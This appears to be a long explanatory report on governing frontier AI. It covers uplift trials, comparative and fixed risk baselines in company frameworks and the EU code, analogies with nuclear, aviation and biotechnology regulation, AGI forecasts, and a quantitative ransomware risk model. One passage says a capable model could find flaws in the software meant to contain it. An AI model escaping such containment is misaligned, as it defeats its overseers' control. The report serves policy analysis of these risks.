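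Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. On one task, the models often gave incorrect answers, which a beginner may not recognise as wrong. The researchers checked for one task whether the people who used AI most did better, and found that they did not. Hong and colleagues conclude that AI models' high scores on written biology tests may overstate how much the models help novices in a real laboratory.

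The trial used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before it ended. It therefore cannot show how much help the much stronger models of 2026 would give. Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial to estimate the "worst-case frontier risk", since people are also getting better at using AI and newer tools build on the basic models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

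A trial with paid volunteers also cannot show whether AI encourages more people to attempt something dangerous. If twice as many people tried and the same share succeeded, the number of successes would double, but a trial like this one would show no effect. More members of the AI group at least started the tasks, so AI may make a first attempt easier.

A comparison with the internet alone does not show what the next model would add to those already in use. This baseline is also becoming harder to reproduce. Four people in the internet-only group admitted to occasionally using AI, against the rules. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions, but it may soon be difficult to recruit novices who have not already learned some biology from a chatbot.

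### "Similarly safe" models in the EU code

The European Union already lets developers use comparison to avoid some duties. Companies can voluntarily sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's chapter on safety and security concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

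Companies that sign this chapter must estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, and they normally have to let independent evaluators test the model. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can skip the independent tests if they cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if they show that the model is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies with the code. To show this, they have to compare the two models' architecture, scores on standard tests and other characteristics. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they also do not have to publish summaries of safety documents for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

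This exception is a sensible way to save effort. If a company releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders tested last month, a complete new round of tests would probably reveal little. The exception is also narrow in practice, because a company rarely knows enough about a competitor's model to make the comparison. It will mostly compare a new model with its own earlier ones, so it cannot easily justify a risky release by citing a competitor's.

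The weak point in this comparison is the evidence that the models are similar. Two models may score the same on a biology test even though only one can order materials online by itself. This is presumably why the code also requires companies to compare other characteristics.

Small differences can add up if each new model is compared only with the one before it. Suppose outsiders have tested model A, and the company shows that B is similar to A within a permitted margin, and later that C is similar to B within the same margin. C could then differ from A by up to twice that margin. The company can avoid this by always comparing new models with one that outsiders have tested.

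### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and the Critical level if it could create an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

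But under a section called "Marginal risk", OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model at either level without comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also find that the change would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the framework came out.

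The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve little if attackers can use another model. Suppose 1,000 attackers first try a careful company's model, which stops 99% of them. The 990 who fail then try a careless competitor's equally capable model, which stops only 60%. The careful company considers relaxing its safeguards so that they stop 70%.

If everyone who gets past the stronger safeguards would also have got past the weaker ones, 400 attackers succeed whether or not the company relaxes its safeguards. But if failing with one model is unrelated to an attacker's chances with the other, 406 attackers succeed before the change (10 with the careful company's model and 396 with the competitor's) and 580 after it (300 and 280). To know whether the change is harmless, the company would need detailed information about how attackers use a rival's product.

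The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor prevents two companies from endlessly undercutting each other, but it still allows the least careful developer to set the standard for everyone. If a third company releases a model that stops only 30% of attackers, the other two could reduce their safeguards to slightly above 30%, provided they judged that this added no meaningful risk.

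In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the existing version on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), a separate document for Californian and European law, sets an absolute test, under which the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels.

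Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, from an absolute test towards a comparative one. It had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but gave up this promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026. Anthropic argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. It says that if one company paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

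The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to following the stricter measures when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not weaken any existing protection. The company also promised to match competitors' protections if they are more effective and it can introduce them at a similar cost.

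OpenAI's clause therefore allows it to do less if a competitor is careless, while Anthropic's requires it to do more if a competitor is careful. The practical difference may be smaller, because Anthropic made the strictest measures conditional from the start, and a single careless competitor could be enough reason never to adopt them.

Anthropic kept this reasoning in version 3.4, from July 2026, but it has since shown that a company can slow down alone. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it postponed the training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security, though no incident had forced it to. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. But a delay of a few weeks does not show what Anthropic would do if a careless rival were about to overtake it.

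### Ten small steps

If regulators compare each model only with its predecessor, the baseline moves with every release. Suppose they allow a new model to be up to 10% riskier than the last one. After n releases that all use the full allowance, the risk is

starting risk × 1.1ⁿ.

| Releases | Risk compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 2.14 |
| 10 | 2.59 |
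| 20 | 6.73 |

The tenth model is about 2.6 times as risky as the model that preceded the first release, although every model passed the test and nobody decided to accept such an increase. If five companies take turns releasing the models, each has released only two of the ten and can truthfully claim that it added little risk.

The evaluators might not notice an increase of one tenth. In the laboratory trial, 6.6% of the people without AI completed the core sequence. A similar trial would need roughly 18,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 7.3%. With 76 or 77 people in each group, the researchers would most likely report no significant difference at every step.

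A developer could object that 10% is a maximum, and that better safeguards may make some releases safer than the last. If five of the ten models were each 10% riskier than the one before and the other five 10% safer, the final model would be about 5% safer than the first. This objection is strong for accidents if people stop using the older models, but much weaker for misuse, because attackers can keep using the riskiest model they can get. If that model is open, its developer cannot withdraw it, so releasing a safer successor will not undo the increase in risk.

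**A fixed baseline** stops the drift by comparing every model with the same starting point. With an allowance of 10% above that point, the first release in the table passes and the second fails. OpenAI does something like this for biological and chemical weapons, where a model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline in its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

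Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, set at double the fastest sustained rate of progress it observed before AI contributed significantly to the work. The Straits Times reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. METR may not have measured progress the way Anthropic's policy specifies, but its finding shows why the baseline's date matters. If Anthropic compared current progress with last year's pace, which AI had already increased, the acceleration would look smaller.

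Some baselines in these documents have no date. In OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the lowest tier for biological and similar weapons includes models with only a "minimal advantage" over public information or search engines. That baseline rises as search engines improve and developers publish more capable open models, so a model that would have stood out in 2021 could look unremarkable now.

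A fixed baseline becomes less useful over time for deciding whether to release a particular model. Suppose the risk was 100 units in 2021, existing models have raised it to 200, and a new one would raise it to 210. The risk would then be more than double its 2021 level, but refusing the release would prevent only 10 of the 110 added units. A moving baseline, which compares the new model with existing ones, measures the 10 units its developer can still prevent, whereas the fixed baseline measures the total that all developers have added. OpenAI's use of the 2021 baseline still makes sense, because a model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards but is not banned.

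**An absolute ceiling** is a fixed limit on risk that does not depend on any earlier model. If society will accept at most 1.5 times the starting risk, the first four releases in the table pass and the fifth fails. Someone has to estimate the risk in absolute terms and choose the limit, as nuclear regulators do for reactors. As with the two solvents, the limit also has to cover what people already use.

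**A limit on cumulative risk** caps the total increase across a series of releases. If ten releases together may raise the risk by 50%, each may add about 4.1% on average, and a company could add less with some models to leave room for one with unusually large benefits. The regulator would have to count all the models that remain in use. If the ten in the table stayed on the market and each caused its own separate harm, together they would pose about 17.5 times the risk of the starting model. That figure is probably too high, because similar models mostly help the same attackers, but 2.6 times is too low if different models are useful for different crimes.

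The budget also has to cover every developer, since attackers do not care which company made a model. If the first company to release a model could use up the whole budget, companies would rush to release theirs first. An authority could avoid this by dividing the budget in advance, but it would then have to decide how much risk a new company may add when established ones have already used most of the budget.

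## What can AI governance learn from nuclear power, aviation and biotechnology?

Nuclear regulators have used numerical risk goals since the 1980s. NASA has collected pilots' reports of near misses since 1976, and biologists have matched laboratory precautions to the danger of an experiment for about as long. People who want rules for AI often propose copying one of these practices. Like IRGC's study of the United States and Europe, a comparison with these fields concerns ways of governing rather than products. It can show what made a rule work elsewhere and whether similar conditions exist for AI.

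### Scoring past oversight systems

*An Integrated Approach to Oversight Assessment for Emerging Technologies* (Kuzma, Paradise and colleagues, 2008) sets out a common list of 28 criteria for judging oversight, narrowed from 66 with the help of experts. Seven criteria concern how an oversight system was developed, such as whether the public had a say. Fifteen concern how the system works, one concerns how much it has changed, and five concern its results, including its effects on health and innovation.

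Several of the same researchers then applied the list to five US systems, hoping to learn how to oversee products that combine nanotechnology with biology. Paradise, Wolf and colleagues (2009), in *Developing U.S. Oversight Strategies for Nanobiotechnology*, report how experts on each system rated it from 0 to 100. The fifth system, gene therapy, had only five respondents. These are some average scores for the other four:

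| Criterion | Drugs | Medical devices | Engineered organisms in food | Workplace chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data requirements | 83 | 65 | 53 | 37 |
| Compliance and enforcement | 74 | 66 | 47 | 39 |
| Monitoring after approval | 57 | 45 | 27 | 25 |
| Capacity | 42 | 41 | 37 | 24 |
| Flexibility | 50 | 51 | 62 | 31 |
| Effect on health and safety | 73 | 64 | 61 | 43 |

Scores like these help identify common weaknesses. After adding evidence from the literature, Paradise and colleagues concluded that all five systems lacked capacity, meaning money, facilities and expertise. An AI regulator could easily have the same problem, even if its rules were good.

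The scores cannot show which features make a system safe. Drugs score highest for health and safety, followed by devices, engineered organisms and workplace chemicals. The four systems rank in the same order on seven of the criteria for how a system arose and works, including the first four in the table. Four systems are too few to tell which of the seven matters.

Paradise and colleagues also checked whether experts who rated a system's features highly also rated its results highly. They found no link that held in all four systems, and they think that probably no single set of features works everywhere. But the test was weak, because even with a true correlation of 0.5 in every system, groups of 14 to 20 experts would have had only about a 7% chance of showing it in all four. A link would also have been hard to interpret, since it might only mean that people who like a system's rules also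 think well of its results. The researchers chose the experts themselves, and about half were academics.

### Safety goals for reactors

When engineers built the first nuclear power plants, they could not calculate the probability of a serious accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) recounts that the regulator instead assumed that certain severe accidents would happen and required several layers of protection. A 1975 study for the commission introduced a method for quantifying the risk, in which analysts trace each chain of failures that could lead to a meltdown and multiply the probabilities along it.

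Suppose a reactor needs emergency cooling once in ten years, and its main pump and backup pump each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, cooling fails once in 100,000 years (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if a tenth of pump failures come from a cause, such as a flood, that disables both pumps, cooling fails about once in 9,000 years.

An absolute limit on risk can start as a comparison with an alternative. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended numerical goals, and in 1980 it proposed a trial set. Most paired an upper limit with a stricter goal. The committee based one pair on a comparison with coal, estimating that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, it proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer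 deaths and a goal of fewer than two.

The NRC adopted its final goals in 1986. One was that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying suddenly in an accident. In later policy, the NRC stressed that these are "goals" and not limits. The advisory committee had likewise wanted the numbers to be yardsticks, because it expected engineering judgement to be the main or only basis for many decisions.

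Engineers can make these calculations because they know a reactor's design and can measure how often its pumps and valves fail. Even so, meltdowns have been more frequent than the committee's goal of less than one per 10,000 reactor-years. Five large power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one per 4,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because one of the five was at Chernobyl, whose design American regulators would not have licensed.

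Engineers can test a reactor's pumps and valves individually and combine their failure rates. They cannot do this with the billions of learned numbers that make up an AI model. The safeguards around a model are more like pumps, since a developer can measure how often a filter misses a dangerous request. But the same trick may get past two filters built from the same model, just as one flood can disable two pumps. Unlike a flood, an attacker also looks for the weakest point.

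### Could AI have numerical risk thresholds?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how numerical risk thresholds might work for the most capable AI models. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. Capability thresholds are easier to test, but they don't account for how many people would try to misuse the capability or how well society could defend itself.

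Koessler and colleagues suggest first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using that limit to set the level of ability at which a model triggers safeguards. To find that level, analysts map the routes from a model's abilities to actual harm and work out when the risk would become too high. A company that has fixed the acceptable risk in advance cannot easily raise it after seeing the estimate. It can also compare the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale, such as expected deaths.

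Other industries show little agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Many regulators accept a one-in-a-million risk of death per year for an individual. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. The NRC's goals cover people who live near a plant, while an AI model could cause harm anywhere in the world.

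Estimating the risk at all is harder. Analysts have few incidents to learn from, so they have to rely on models and expert opinion. Companies know what their systems can do, but they know less than governments about potential attackers and have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to divide a biological attack into five steps, from the idea to the release, and ask different experts about each.

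This makes it harder to manipulate the result, but errors still build up. Suppose the experts' combined estimate is one in a million per year and the limit is one in 100,000. If each of the five estimates is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the combined estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about 12, so the true risk could easily exceed the limit. If the experts are too optimistic by a factor of three at every step, the true risk is 243 times their estimate.

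A rough estimate can still be enough when the risk is far from the limit. If the experts had estimated one in 100, the risk would be well above the limit even if their estimate were 243 times too high. Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, such estimates inform decisions about AI without determining them, which is similar to how the NRC's committee meant its goals to be used.

Later researchers have tried to improve the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for linking a model's abilities to real harm and applies them to cyberattacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. These networks can show which estimate matters most, but people still have to supply the probabilities.

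Practice has changed less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that defines its critical threshold in words, as the point where a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the developer's threat scenarios. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that companies still rely mainly on capability thresholds. They also find very little evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, so an analyst who knew the risk of a model without safeguards would still struggle to say how much risk remained once they were added.

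AI researchers may learn to estimate failure rates well, as reactor builders eventually did. But a reactor runs for decades with much the same design, while a developer may replace an AI model within months, before anyone has learned how often it fails.

### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Governments declare their plutonium and enriched uranium, and inspectors weigh the material, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a store should contain 100 kilograms and the inspectors find 92, the government has to explain the difference.

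Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology because both could do irreversible harm across the world. But he notes that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex facilities, whereas AI models spread cheaply once their weights are public. Someone can also steal a model by copying it, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

The specialised chips used to train AI models are the nearest equivalent of plutonium. Few companies make the most advanced ones, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But regulators can't tell what chips computed by counting them, and running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it. European law classes models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as potentially posing systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues think such thresholds are suitable only as a first filter, because the amount of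 computation used in training is a poor measure of danger.

Even nuclear inspectors could not rely on counting material alone. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA inspected its declared sites. The agency later sought the right to visit undeclared sites. AI inspectors would probably need similar access, including to computers that a developer rents in another country.

### Certificates and near misses in aviation

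American aviation regulators say that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. As with driverless cars, testing alone could not show that a design meets this standard, because 1,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night for more than 340 years without such a failure. Engineers estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of parts. The regulator then certifies a particular design, and the manufacturer needs approval for major changes to it.

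The result of a risk assessment depends on assumptions about how people will act as well as how parts will perform. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction of new control software on its 737 MAX within seconds. After such malfunctions in 2018 and 2019, two crews could not regain control, and 346 people died.

A regulator could certify a fixed version of an AI system for a narrow job, such as scoring breast X-rays. But no one can list every job a general-purpose model might be used for. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what such a model can do also depends on users' instructions and on the tools and other systems connected to it. A certificate for the model alone would therefore not cover all the ways people might use it or the systems they might connect it to.

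Aviation's confidential reporting looks easier to copy. In 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. NASA has since run a national reporting system. It removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

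Such reports are valuable because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on the same routes, so other crews can learn from one crew's mistake. AI partly meets this condition, because millions of people use the same model and a failure that one user notices may recur for many others. But users often cannot recognise a failure, and a report may be out of date once a new model arrives. Pilots also have a personal reason to report a confusing landing approach, since they may have to fly it again, whereas an engineer at an AI company may see reporting mainly as a risk to their job.

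Ziosi and colleagues warn that AI incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent events that attract publicity. Pilots' reports are also voluntary and cannot show how often something happens. These limits matter less if the purpose is to discover unknown dangers, but neither kind of report can supply the probabilities needed for a numerical threshold.

### Containment and staged release in biotechnology

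In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different species. Scientists who met at Asilomar in California the next year proposed matching precautions to the estimated danger, and the US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories. Researchers also used weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would probably do little harm. As they gained experience, the authorities relaxed many rules. Developers of engineered crops likewise moved from greenhouses to small field trials before selling seed.

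In biotechnology, physical barriers and weakened organisms gave scientists time to learn before a mistake could spread. An AI developer can do something similar by testing a model on isolated computers, then offering it to a few customers through its own servers, where the developer can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Kolt and colleagues think that AI systems in closed environments probably pose less severe risks, because failures cannot spread as easily to other networks.

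However, a model is useful largely because it can exchange information with the outside world. A model that is good at finding security flaws may also find one in the software meant to contain it, whereas a bacterium cannot search for weaknesses in a laboratory's containment. Developers could try to weaken a model by leaving information about dangerous biology out of its training data, but neither this nor containment would remain effective once they published the weights.

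As with driverless taxis, a small release can fail to reveal dangers that appear only at scale, such as a million copies of a trading model selling the same shares at once. Developers therefore have to keep monitoring after the last stage. Such monitoring has been weak in biotechnology. In a survey by Paradise and colleagues, experts gave US oversight of engineered organisms only 27 points out of 100 for monitoring after approval.

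### One regime for every emerging technology?

Baum (2013), in *Seven Reasons For Integrated Emerging Technologies Governance*, argues that a single authority overseeing all these fields would be more efficient and effective than a separate regime for each technology. Some of his reasons concern services that every regime needs. One forecasting team could look for new technologies, one set of rules could govern what laboratories disclose, and one policy could protect whistleblowers. The authority could also develop skill in weighing helpful uses against harmful ones.

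Baum argues on political grounds that legislators would have to overcome the usual obstacles only once, and that government, industry and campaign groups could form lasting working relationships. Finally, he argues that because the risks all originate in research and development, a regulator can concentrate on a few laboratories, whereas a climate change regulator has to deal with what ordinary people do every day.

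This last reason fits AI less well now, because much of the danger arises when people use a finished model or connect it to other systems. Staff who understand viruses may know little about language models, so a single authority would still need specialist departments. Those departments could fail to talk to each other, as separate agencies do. Paradise and colleagues found poor communication between centres within the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates both drugs and medical devices.

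They also found evidence in Baum's favour. Poor communication between agencies left gaps in safety data on engineered organisms and gene therapy, and may have contributed to injuries and a death in gene therapy. But they recommend better coordination rather than a merger, because agencies with different duties see different problems and can check one another. If a single authority were captured by industry or misjudged how much caution was enough, it could make the same mistake for every technology.

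Governments could adopt much of Baum's proposal without creating a single regulator. A shared office could forecast new technologies and receive whistleblowers' reports, then send the forecasts and reports to specialist agencies. It would need the power to require the agencies to respond, or they could ignore it.

### Choosing analogies fairly

Critics of such comparisons object that people pick the analogy that suits their conclusion. Someone who wants licences and inspectors can compare AI with nuclear weapons, while someone who wants few rules can compare it with the personal computer, and both can point to real similarities. Makrehchi partly avoids this problem by using several comparisons, including nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and earlier computing.

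He argues that institutions eventually absorbed every past upheaval, including the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people. Eventual recovery is a low standard for a policy. His choice of history is also biased, because nobody could have recorded a disaster that left no survivors. The absence of one from the record is therefore weak evidence that none can happen.

In *Nanotechnology, Risk, and Oversight*, Kuzma and Priest (2010) distinguish two ways of choosing past cases and find both useful. Researchers can compare whole technologies, such as biotechnology and nanotechnology, or similar products, such as engineered crops and agricultural products made with nanotechnology. For AI, comparing similar products would mean comparing diagnostic software with other medical devices. This approach suits narrow systems better than general-purpose models, which don't closely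 resemble any of the many products they have something in common with.

Researchers should decide how to select cases before they look at the results, and they should include failures. A study of whether AI needs incident reporting, for example, could cover every industry that has tried it, including health care. England's health service collected millions of incident reports, but the safety researcher Carl Macrae argued in 2016 that health care had put too much effort into collecting reports and too little into investigating them.

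American and British regulators asked companies to volunteer information about their nanomaterials, and Paradise and colleagues report that very few took part. The companies had little to gain from disclosure, whereas NASA's aviation safety reporting scheme relies on individuals, whom it protects from punishment. A voluntary scheme that asked AI companies to report their own failures would resemble the nanomaterial schemes more than NASA's.

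## How can rules for AI be made while experts disagree and the technology changes?

Nuclear and aviation regulators improved their rules over decades, while reactors and airliners changed slowly. Legislators writing rules for advanced AI have less time, and their advisers disagree about how fast it will improve and with what effects. Advanced AI is a clear case of deep uncertainty, because people dispute how it works, how likely the outcomes are and how to value them.

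### How far apart are the forecasts?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, said 2047.

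The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts the arrival of a narrower "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again in August, in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

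The 22-year gap between 2028 and 2050 exaggerates the disagreement, because AI could replace programmers long before it outperforms lawyers and accountants. The 2050 date also applies only if AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the panel's figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

Forecasters disagree about what would follow from automated research. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Some people expect AI that can do AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt the effect would be so dramatic. People in both groups can accept the same test result and still expect different futures because they disagree about how the system works.

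Experts could remove only part of this uncertainty by discussing their views. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed on the same central estimate.

The forecasts also shift quickly. FutureSearch (2026) tracked a group of well-known forecasters and found that during 2025 most of them moved their AGI dates later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. The panel also had trouble forecasting over a much shorter period. It predicted how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when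 the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Another difficulty is that the AGI question asks whether panellists will agree that AGI exists, so an answer is partly a forecast of other people's opinions. The institute revised an earlier publication, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers criticised how it had presented a similar question.

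People also disagree about whether the changes would be good. In the 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Different predictions probably explain some of this gap, but people who fear for their jobs may also count different things as progress.

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, concludes that "risk" is the wrong word for some AI technologies because nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk and requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate how likely harm is. Fry's objection applies more to those estimates than to the sorting. The Act classes many systems as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or border control, and legislators can decide that these uses need care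 without knowing any probabilities.

### Pooling what is known

The *International AI Safety Report* is the best-known attempt to agree on the evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired its second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 100 experts contributed. It summarises research for governments without recommending particular policies. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, reports its finding that AI is improving quickly but unevenly, so a system may excel at hard problems but fail at some kinds of counting. Some harms, such as fraud and fake intimate images, are already happening, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

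The safety report calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait. Xavier adds that the OECD has described several possible paths for AI up to 2030, from a plateau to faster progress, but declined to assign them probabilities because the evidence cannot rule any of them out. Robust decision making needs scenarios like these, but someone still has to estimate how each policy would perform in them.

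The United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and no more than two may come from the same country. They are to publish a yearly summary of the evidence, which should inform policy without prescribing it. The panel could be especially useful to governments without their own AI developers or testing institutes. But a shared summary of the research will not give ministers an estimate of the expected damage, which a risk threshold requires.

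Structured surveys come closer to supplying it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, eight times as many as rated the four synthetic-biology products. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. In one scenario, the experts assumed that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. But these experts chose to work on AI's harms, and surveying many of them does not correct for any extra worry they share.

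### A risk model for cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) combined test results with expert estimates to quantify the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They argue that companies using capability thresholds don't measure the risk itself, so the companies can't know how much their safeguards reduce it or whether those safeguards are sufficient.

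They began by choosing nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they calculated

yearly damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

They estimated each factor first for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using crime statistics, past cases and an expert's review. One scenario concerns a gang of about ten people with $1 million who break into small and medium-sized companies, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The chance of success depends on several steps:

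| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Reaching other machines | 65% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% |
| Getting the victim to pay | about 30% |

Multiplying the first five probabilities gives about an 11% chance that the gang gets as far as encrypting the files. If AI made each of these steps a tenth more likely to succeed, the chance would rise to about 18%. A test of any single step could easily miss a one-tenth improvement.

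To link AI's abilities to these factors, Murray and colleagues used two sets of 40 tasks each, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, while BountyBench uses real security flaws that companies had paid people to find. In the autumn of 2025, the best scores they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Experts had to judge, for example, how many more gangs would attempt such attacks if an AI could solve a particular puzzle.

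Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. Each estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess and upper and lower bounds for each of the 50 combinations. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop, then estimated everything again. A computer then drew a value for each factor from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to show how widely the total could vary.

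This took so much work that the nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and one real expert checked the results for implausible values. They estimated that the AI of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing, and that the damage would be higher still if AI could solve all the tasks. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios.

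AI appeared to reduce the damage in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the apparent reduction comes from the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off some of the very costly outcomes and lowered the average.

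The ransomware scenario is the only one in which human experts and experts simulated by AI estimated the same things. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its factors, the two groups' estimates of the total increase could differ more than tenfold. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI. The human experts made mistakes too, including one who gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI.

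Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their model's exact numbers. The model assumes that attackers get past every safeguard and that defenders do not improve, and it cannot represent kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. It also treats the AI of late 2025 as current, but OpenAI has since placed its model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. For now, the risk model is mainly useful for locating disagreements. Two experts who argue about whether AI makes ransomware more dangerous can find that they agree about break-ins but disagree about how many new gangs will form.

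### Weighing policies as well as risks

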